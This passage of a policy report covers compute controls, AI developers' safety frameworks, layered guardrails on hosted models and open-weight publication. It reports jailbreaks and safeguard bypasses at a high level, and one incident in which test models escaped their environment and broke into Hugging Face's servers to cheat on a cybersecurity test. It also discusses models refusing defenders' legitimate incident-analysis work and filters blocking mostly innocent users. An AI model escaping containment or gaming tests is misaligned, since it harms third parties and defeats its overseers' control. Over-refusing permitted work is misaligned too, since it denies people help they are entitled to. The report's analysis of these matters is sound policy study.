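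Cloud companies also have a continuing relationship with each customer, including a contract and a billing arrangement, so governments can require them to run "know your customer" checks like those in banking. The November rule requires data centres to investigate whether anyone in China or the other listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. A customer can still hide behind a shell company or resell access, and checking ownership doesn't show what the customer is computing.

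These duties come from export law and are narrower than a general requirement to identify customers. The Commerce Department proposed a broader requirement in January 2024, under which American cloud companies would verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models. Congress may also legislate controls on remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, but the bill also needed the Senate's approval. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would expand BIS's authority over foreigners' use of controlled technology through the cloud. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* advises companies to expect more customer verification.

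Chip makers and cloud companies cannot easily tell medical research from weapons work. A laboratory training a model on viral proteins to design a vaccine may use the same chips for the same number of hours as one trying to make a virus more dangerous. Inspecting the customer's data and code would again raise the problem of trade secrets, and might expose patients' records. Sastry and colleagues propose research into monitoring that would reveal the type of work without exposing its contents. The November rule already depends on a similar distinction. It exempts systems that recommend products and posts, so a data centre's operator must somehow establish that a customer is running one.

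Like the banks that served spammers, cloud companies lose money when they turn customers away. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule. Some of that computing would presumably have gone to harmless uses.

Political abuse is a greater worry with the cloud because access can end quickly. An official who can have customers disconnected could use that power against a critic or a foreign competitor. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the main risks of compute governance. They recommend procedural safeguards, regular reviews of which technologies to control, and limiting these controls to risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs. Even ordinary chip licensing involves much discretion. AsiaOne reports that the decision to allow H200 sales followed a summit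 between the American and Chinese presidents and months of lobbying by NVIDIA's chief executive. Lawmakers are also examining whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore into the diversion of chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

### Which harms depend on large amounts of computing

The case for intervening in chips and cloud computing is strongest when a harm requires training a new, highly capable model. Few organisations can do that, and they need thousands of chips in one place or closely linked, so a licence or reporting rule would affect relatively few customers. Such a rule could keep a reckless developer from starting a training run, or at least give a government advance notice of it.

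Rules for data centres would not affect a deepfake made on a home computer, because the model already exists, the user owns the only chip involved, and no cloud company sees the request. If the user goes through an online app instead, that app may run on rented chips, and its cloud provider could close the app's account after a complaint. The provider would usually learn about the images only from someone else.

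Controls on computing can stop some cyberattacks but not others. A cloud company can shut down a large group of agents that an attacker is running on its machines, but a smaller attack may need only a few chips or a stolen account. If the attacker uses a hosted model, the model's developer is better placed to intervene.

Chip controls could delay a new general-purpose model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. They would do little about a small model trained only on biological data, or about a general-purpose model whose weights are already public.

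## Voluntary commitments by model developers

A developer can test a model before anyone else uses it and, if it hosts the model, see every request. Chip makers and cloud companies can do neither. For several years, governments mostly relied on developers' promises to use this position well.

### From pledges to company frameworks

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to have outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments set no level of danger at which a company would hold a model back, and no penalty for breaking them.

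At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents went further, each promising to publish a safety framework defining the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. xAI and the French company Mistral signed, but DeepSeek did not.

In September 2023, Anthropic published a framework of if-then commitments, which required the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of ability. In a post on the third version of this policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require such frameworks by law, though companies still decide most of what goes into them.

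### One framework, step by step

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February 2026, and the company had made three smaller updates by the end of May. The policy's treatment of biological weapons shows how such a framework is meant to work.

The policy starts with a capability threshold. An AI system reaches the lower of the policy's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it.

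Anthropic then has to judge whether a model has reached the threshold, and this has proved difficult. The company reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. However, a model that answers questions well may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. Anthropic has supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. In May 2025, still uncertain, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

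These safeguards include classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content, and exemptions for trusted users such as researchers. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and protects its model weights from theft. The safeguards should support a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the model would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

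Anthropic bases its decision on whether to proceed on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

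The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for proceeding relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress and if Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge its conclusions. The experts can publish criticism but cannot stop a release.

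Anthropic can also release a significantly more capable model between reports if it publishes a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving deployment decisions, so the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz slightly overstates his objection, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy has no gate before deployment. But the officer works for Anthropic, and no one outside the company has a veto.

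### Why developers' promises are attractive

Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so a few commitments can cover most of those models. These companies also know the models best. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that applications can inherit a security flaw from the model they run on, so a developer that fixes the flaw protects all those applications. They also see an advantage in leaving highly technical tests to specialists outside government.

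Companies can also act faster than legislators. Colorado passed an AI law in May 2024 and then postponed it until at least June 2026. In that period, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against biological weapons, though no statute required them. Anthropic could act on a suspicion, whereas a regulator might first have had to prove that the danger was real.

Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better classifiers, because it needed them before it could launch a model. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible, because a safety team is in a stronger position to argue about a launch date if it can cite a public promise.

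A company can weaken a promise just as quickly. In May 2025, the month Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards, it also narrowed the security standard that came with them, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

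### How well companies keep their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing about it would also score zero, so the study is a better measure of how much outsiders can verify than of how companies behave.

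In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers grade companies on their safety practices more broadly. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades, with Mistral last. Two of the three had signed the Seoul commitments, so signing evidently did not guarantee good practice. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and the grades depend on its reviewers' judgement.

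Anthropic has also reviewed its own conduct, and in October 2024 it admitted to several lapses in the first year of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which could make a dangerous model look safer than it was. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Its remedies included extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

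A company can weaken its voluntary commitments over time and still comply with the current version. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

### Why both of two careful developers might relax

Competition can push developers to weaken their safeguards even if all of them would prefer not to. Suppose that two developers, A and B, share a market worth $10 billion a year. If their safeguards are equally strict, or equally lax, each earns $5 billion. If only one relaxes its safeguards, it can release models sooner and refuse fewer customers, so it earns $8 billion and the other earns $2 billion. Each developer that relaxes also makes a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of $2 billion to both companies through lawsuits and lost trust.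 These invented numbers give the following results, in billions of dollars:

| | B keeps its safeguards | B relaxes its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safeguards** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 0, B earns 6 |
| **A relaxes its safeguards** | A earns 6, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A can earn 6 instead of 5 by relaxing its own. If B relaxes its safeguards, A can earn 1 instead of 0 by doing the same. B faces the same choice, so both relax and earn 1 each, although they would each earn 5 if both kept their safeguards. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

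A promise changes the result only if breaking it is expensive. In this example, if relaxing safeguards led to a fine or loss of customers worth more than $1 billion, each developer would do better to keep them whatever the other did. Customers could also solve the problem by preferring safer products. If a developer that relaxed its safeguards alone would earn less than $7 billion in sales instead of $8 billion, neither would have a reason to relax. Anthropic hoped for something like this when it wrote its first policy, and called it a "race to the top".

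The two developers also compete year after year, so A could promise to keep its safeguards for as long as B does. If B then relaxed its safeguards, it would gain $1 billion that year and lose $4 billion in each later year. But A must be able to see what B is doing, and the low disclosure scores suggest this would be difficult. It gets harder with more companies, especially if some never made any commitments.

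Some people inside the industry describe such a race. Jacob Coxon, who did research at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, said both companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026).

### When one developer says yes

Suppose five developers host equally capable models and four of them refuse a certain harmful request. A user who tries the five in random order needs three attempts on average to find the one that complies. If each attempt takes ten minutes, the refusals delay the user by about 20 minutes.

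In the earlier formula, coverage is 80% and detection is perfect, but displacement is close to 100%, so the four developers prevent almost nothing. Even if one in ten blocked users gave up, the four would prevent only 8% of the harm. If the fifth developer also began to refuse, users would have no hosted model to switch to. The last developer's promise is therefore worth far more than any of the first four, though that developer is usually the least interested in making it.

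When four developers' models refuse harmful requests and a fifth developer's model does not, the refusals are more effective if the fifth model is less capable. Almost any image generator can make a sexual deepfake, so refusals by the best developers do little to prevent that harm. Guiding a novice through making a biological weapon takes a much more capable model. If only the four careful developers have such a model, their refusals work until the fifth catches up.

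A developer's precautions can reduce some risks even if every other developer is careless. Anthropic's policy also covers one such risk, that an AI system working inside the company sabotages the training of its successors.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's original policy contained a commitment to pause. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company was to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped this. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks all leading developers should do:

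| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | What every leading developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its existing safeguards | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | Even well-resourced groups are unlikely to get past the safeguards or misuse stolen weights |
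| Sabotage by an AI system with extensive access | Report on its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or greatly accelerating the work of top research teams | Do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have outsiders review its reports | No user, thief or employee could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one itself |

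Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard in the first and third rows. It makes no such prediction for the second row. For the fourth, it says it cannot guarantee safety on its own. The gap between the plan and the recommendation is therefore widest for the most dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, which weakened the evidence it could present to other companies and to governments. Politicians had come to care more about competitiveness than about safety. And some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND, for example, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that doing so would have undermined the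 policy's purpose.

Its main argument is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

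The example of the five developers supports part of this, because a determined user could switch to another developer if one paused. But any developer that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and most developers probably do think that. The change is also hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul, which did not depend on what competitors did.

Anthropic's policy also departs from ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable and then reduces the risk to that level. It finds that safety practices for advanced AI often fit poorly with such established methods. The policy now allows Anthropic to proceed when the total risk from the industry's models is high, if the company publishes an argument that its own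 models add relatively little.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. The first is when it has, or will very soon have, a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match. Neither commitment applies if even one close competitor lacks such measures. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

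Mowshowitz writes that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy and published its reasons, but it withdrew the promise to pause just as that promise was about to become hard to keep. Two weeks earlier, it had said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

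Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a different objection, that the policy focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harm from the start. People have already used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for fraud and to steal data from the Mexican government. None of the four capabilities in the table covers sexual deepfakes or ordinary cyberattacks. Anthropic leaves such misuse to its usage policy, which has no comparable system of thresholds and reports.

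### The November statement and the training delay

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised it. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

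The signatories disagree about most other questions in AI policy. They include Nate Soares, who heads an institute that has long warned of disaster from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some have business interests, such as Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate for its commitment to pause, but the word "quietly" is unfair because the company announced the February change publicly.

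Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. As part of the effort, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to projects that include alignment. The delay applies to training and leaves existing models available, although some news reports described it as a pause in releasing models.

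So a leading developer can slow down without a law or a binding promise, at least for six weeks. Anthropic's shares even rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A short delay may hurt a developer less than the payoff table assumes, or investors may value a reputation for safety. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, and its policy would not prevent it from starting sooner if a competitor pulled ahead.

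## Guardrails on models the developer hosts

The developer of a hosted model receives every request on its own computers, so it can put guardrails around the model as well as inside it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published just before the release of GPT-6 Astra, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers that scan the traffic, and later detection of misuse. Anthropic uses a similar combination. It releases its most capable models in pairs with the same weights. The Fable version has stricter safeguards and is available to the public, while the Mythos version is for vetted users.

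### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a hosted model to find a security flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The user may be testing their own company's software or planning to break into someone else's.

The developer can start by checking the account. The account may include an email address, a payment card and a record of earlier requests, but the developer can't tell from these why the user wants the code. People also open accounts under false names. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people who distill its models often use thousands of fake accounts. Even an honest user's account may lack basic information. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026).

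The request then reaches an input filter, usually a classifier much smaller than the main model. To build one, the developer writes rules about what is dangerous, prepares examples based on them, and trains the classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifier scores each new request, and the service blocks any that score above a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more attackers but also more innocent users. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". The filter can't determine who owns the program in our example. It may also miss a harmful purpose that only becomes clear over several conversations, a weakness that OpenAI says it has worked on for Astra.

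If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse, because developers train it on examples in which the right answer is to decline. The model understands more of the conversation than a small classifier can, but it cannot check the user's claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5.

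An output filter scans the model's answer, so it can catch working attack code even when the request looked innocent, though it can't determine where the user will run the code. When a classifier blocks something on a Fable model, the service notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus series.

Later review covers the whole account, so it can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. It requires stored conversations, and many businesses don't want their AI supplier to keep any. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it stored Mythos-class traffic for 30 days, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*. It has since announced a system that keeps the data in the customer's cloud storage and by default leaves any human review to the customer. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can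 use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, which presumably leaves little to review.

Finally, the developer can close the account. OpenAI can also take a milder step and make the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts the company considers high-risk. Either step may come too late. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes files recovered from a server that an attacker had hijacked. The attacker had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for most of the attacks and OpenAI's Codex for a few.

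### How strong the layers are

Developers produce most of the published measurements themselves. The Fable 5 results below come from SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026), and the Astra result comes from OpenAI.

| Model and test | Result | Limits of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, offensive cyber tasks with no attempt to evade the safeguards | 100% blocked | Says little about determined attackers |
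| Fable 5, automated attacks over 400 turns | 5.4% succeeded, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8 | Mostly simple tasks |
| Fable 5, an outside partner's single harmful cyber requests, using 30 publicly known evasion techniques | None succeeded | Single requests only |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber requests designed to get past its safeguards | 91.5% refused, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Number of requests not stated |
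| Fable 5, normal use | Under 5% of sessions fell back to a weaker model | Includes correct blocks |

Both companies made large improvements over their earlier models. In OpenAI's test, the share of requests the model did not refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI credits new training of the model itself. Its classifiers are a separate layer and may stop some of the remaining 8.5%, but it is unclear how many, because layers can share weaknesses.

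There is much less evidence on false alarms. The 5% figure is an upper limit on all disruption, averaged over a user base that includes many people who never ask about security or biology. Anthropic's notes on its own benchmarks show that the safeguards also sometimes interrupted tests of business workflows and general computer use, and Fable 5 scored zero on the affected tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic said users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for security flaws, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do.

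Developers say little about what guardrails cost. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring Astra has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. This monitoring looks for unauthorised actions by the model, not misuse by users, but classifiers for misuse also need computing power. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5.

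Independent comparisons show that the strongest results are not typical of the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for six developers' models. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, they ranged from 0.98 for GPT-5 to 0.40 for Grok 4. All six scored at least 0.95 on XSTest, which checks, among other things, whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. At least on such simple tests, refusing more harmful requests did not come with more needless refusals. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to defeat the safeguards of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the most secure model cost over a hundred times as much to defeat as the least secure, which an attacker can target first.

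Determined experts still find "jailbreaks", or ways around a model's safeguards, in the best systems. Testers found a handful in more than 1,000 hours of work on Fable 5. Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them.

One such failure led the US government to impose the restriction on foreign nationals three days after Fable 5's release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that much weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the restrictions ended after about three weeks. Anthropic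 says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but no figures accompany that assessment.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the proposal, severity would depend on how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, since other models could do the same work.

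### Most blocked users are innocent

Even an accurate filter blocks many more legitimate users than attackers if attackers are rare. Suppose that a service receives a million security-related requests, each from a different person, and that 1,000 of them are malicious. The filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

- attackers stopped: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- legitimate users blocked: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

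Only 950 of the 10,940 blocked users, or about 9%, are attackers, and another 50 attackers get through. Detecting every attacker would stop those 50 but still leave 9,990 legitimate users blocked. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would lower that number to 999.

A safety margin makes the imbalance worse. If the developer lowers the threshold so that the filter catches 99% of malicious requests but also blocks 5% of legitimate ones, it stops 40 more attackers and blocks 39,960 more legitimate users, about 1,000 for each additional attacker. That tradeoff could be reasonable for preventing a biological weapon, but it would be absurd for preventing spam.

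The burden on users also depends on what they get instead when they are blocked. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's launch, argues that users who fall back to Opus 5% of the time should compare this with having to use Opus all the time, because Anthropic would not have released the new model without the safeguards. This is a good answer for most people, but it doesn't help someone whose work the weaker model also refuses.

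### How guardrails hindered an investigation

In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into the internal servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline of the intrusion and identify the stolen credentials.

They first sent the material to leading hosted models. It contained real attack commands and code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The models that refused were Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, so falling back from Fable to Opus would not have solved the problem.

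Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company, which would have been impossible with a hosted model.

The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) explains that they had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had switched off their safeguards to measure their full abilities, while guardrails still applied to the investigators. After retrospective testing, OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

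Hugging Face says the case is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers before an attack. The company's business depends on open-weight models, so it stands to benefit from this advice. But its account of the refusals is consistent with Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), which reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models.

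### Can a model be safe by itself?

Hugging Face's requests could have come from an attacker studying the same commands. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that misuse is usually this hard to tell apart from legitimate use. Whether an output causes harm depends on what someone does with it, and an attacker can leave that out of the request. The model then has to either help with all ordinary work of that kind or refuse all of it.

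Phishing is Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example. The email may say only that a deadline is approaching and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the linked web page, which the model never receives, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Disinformation raises the same difficulty, since someone can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

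They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its outputs. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites, for example, work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Engineers in older fields routinely account for context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that a safety assessment of a self-driving car considers the roads, speed limits and weather it will encounter, whereas work on advanced AI models usually looks at dangers that do not depend on any particular application.

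Like Curl and Rozenshtein, Narayanan and Kapoor treat child sexual abuse material as harmful in any context, and they think it important that models refuse to make it. They originally listed sexual deepfakes of adults as another exception, but withdrew this after a reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person in the image consented. Developers can still block all requests for intimate images, and many do. This blocks some legitimate requests, but far fewer than a ban on writing emails would.

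Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the product or its setting, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Biology supports his view. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that a model certain not to help bioterrorists would have to refuse to assist with any bioengineering, and they gave this as a reason not to rely on the model. Two years later, Anthropic accepted a restriction close to that one when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

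Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains this by citing company tests, which indicated that the model could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else. The 2024 essay had noted that information on creating pathogens was already on the internet, but accepted that AI could potentially help with the harder practical steps. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology were fairly easy to separate from dangerous ones.

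Anthropic continued to block professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design on Fable 5, because useful and harmful work can involve the same steps. For example, the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In these fields, the essay is right that the text of a request will not show whether the person behind it wants a drug or a poison.

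A developer can learn more from an account than from a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count this as a possible safety advantage of hosted models. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests together and may be able to connect them to an attack that has already happened.

Suppose, in addition to the earlier numbers, that one account in 1,000 is malicious, each account sends 20 requests, and the filter makes its errors at random. If the developer investigates only accounts with at least three flagged requests, about one in 1,000 innocent accounts will qualify by chance. Nearly every account that sends five or more malicious requests will also qualify. About half of the investigated accounts would then be malicious, compared with 9% of the blocked requests.

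In practice, however, errors cluster in certain accounts. A security team sends suspicious-looking requests all day, so its account would be flagged almost immediately. The developer can clear the account only if it knows who the users are. Narayanan and Kapoor also complained in 2024 that developers published too little for anyone to judge how well their monitoring worked.

### Verified access for professionals

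Developers have started to collect the missing context through verified access, in which professionals prove who they are and receive a less restricted model. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's cybersecurity programme had reached thousands of individuals and organisations by May 2026. The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, gives access to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some members can also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is less likely to refuse high-risk tasks.

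Individual applicants must be adults and set up stronger account security, so that verified accounts are harder to steal. OpenAI considers their identity, their intended use and whether they can improve security for others, and approval is not automatic. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* adds conditions for companies that use the restricted models on behalf of clients. These conditions can include an agreed scope for each test, logging and human oversight. The clients never get direct access to the models.

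Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. Participants in the life sciences program can use Mythos 5.1 for professional research, with the model's other safeguards still in place. OpenAI's biology programme is open only to selected institutions that already have a contract with the company. OpenAI says in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that it considers these institutions' biosafety and security controls, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

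If 80% of the 9,990 wrongly blocked users in the earlier example passed verification, 7,992 could continue their work. If 2% of the 950 blocked attackers also passed, 19 attackers would have access to a less restricted model. That risk may be acceptable in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to fix flaws. For biological weapons, 19 would be far too many, which is a good reason to restrict biology programmes to institutions that can supervise their staff.

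Verification takes time, so a company has to apply before a break-in. It also favours established organisations over students, independent researchers and small firms, and gives developers considerable power to decide who counts as a legitimate defender. Access can also depend on nationality. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September 2026, only certain American organisations could use it, although Anthropic was negotiating wider access with the US government. A foreign hospital under attack would have needed another model, and could have used an open-weight one without anyone's approval.

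## The decision to publish model weights

A developer that hosts its own model can tighten or loosen access at any time, but it loses that ability once it publishes the weights. Other companies and governments keep some control after publication, and one developer's decision does not bind other developers. Many people who worry about misuse nevertheless treat publication as the last point at which anyone can prevent it, and they are mostly right about what the developer itself loses.

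### From closed to open

Developers have several options between keeping a model to themselves and publishing everything about it:

| Form of access | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Everything |
| Hosted, for vetted partners | Answers, under a contract | Monitor, refuse, suspend users, replace or withdraw the model |
| Hosted, for the public | Answers | The same, though it knows less about its users |
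| Weights for approved researchers | A copy, under conditions | Take action against a researcher who breaks the conditions |
| Published weights | A copy for anyone | Publish a better version and hope people switch |
| Full open source | Weights, training code and data | The same |

Few advanced models reach the last row. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often call a model "open" when they have released only its weights. Outsiders can then run and change the model, but they cannot reproduce it from scratch.

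The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, a developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to detect and stop misuse, improve the safeguards, control access and withdraw the model. If the developer discovers a week later that the model has a dangerous ability, it can publish a corrected version, but the old one still works and an attacker has no reason to replace it.

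Published weights usually come with a licence, which may prohibit certain uses. Özcan and colleagues note that people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited military use. A licence may restrain a company that can be sued and has a reputation to protect, but it does little to stop an anonymous hacker.

### Is publication the last choke point?

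Some argue that nobody can recall copies of published model weights and that anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards, so all protection supposedly has to come from the decision made before release.

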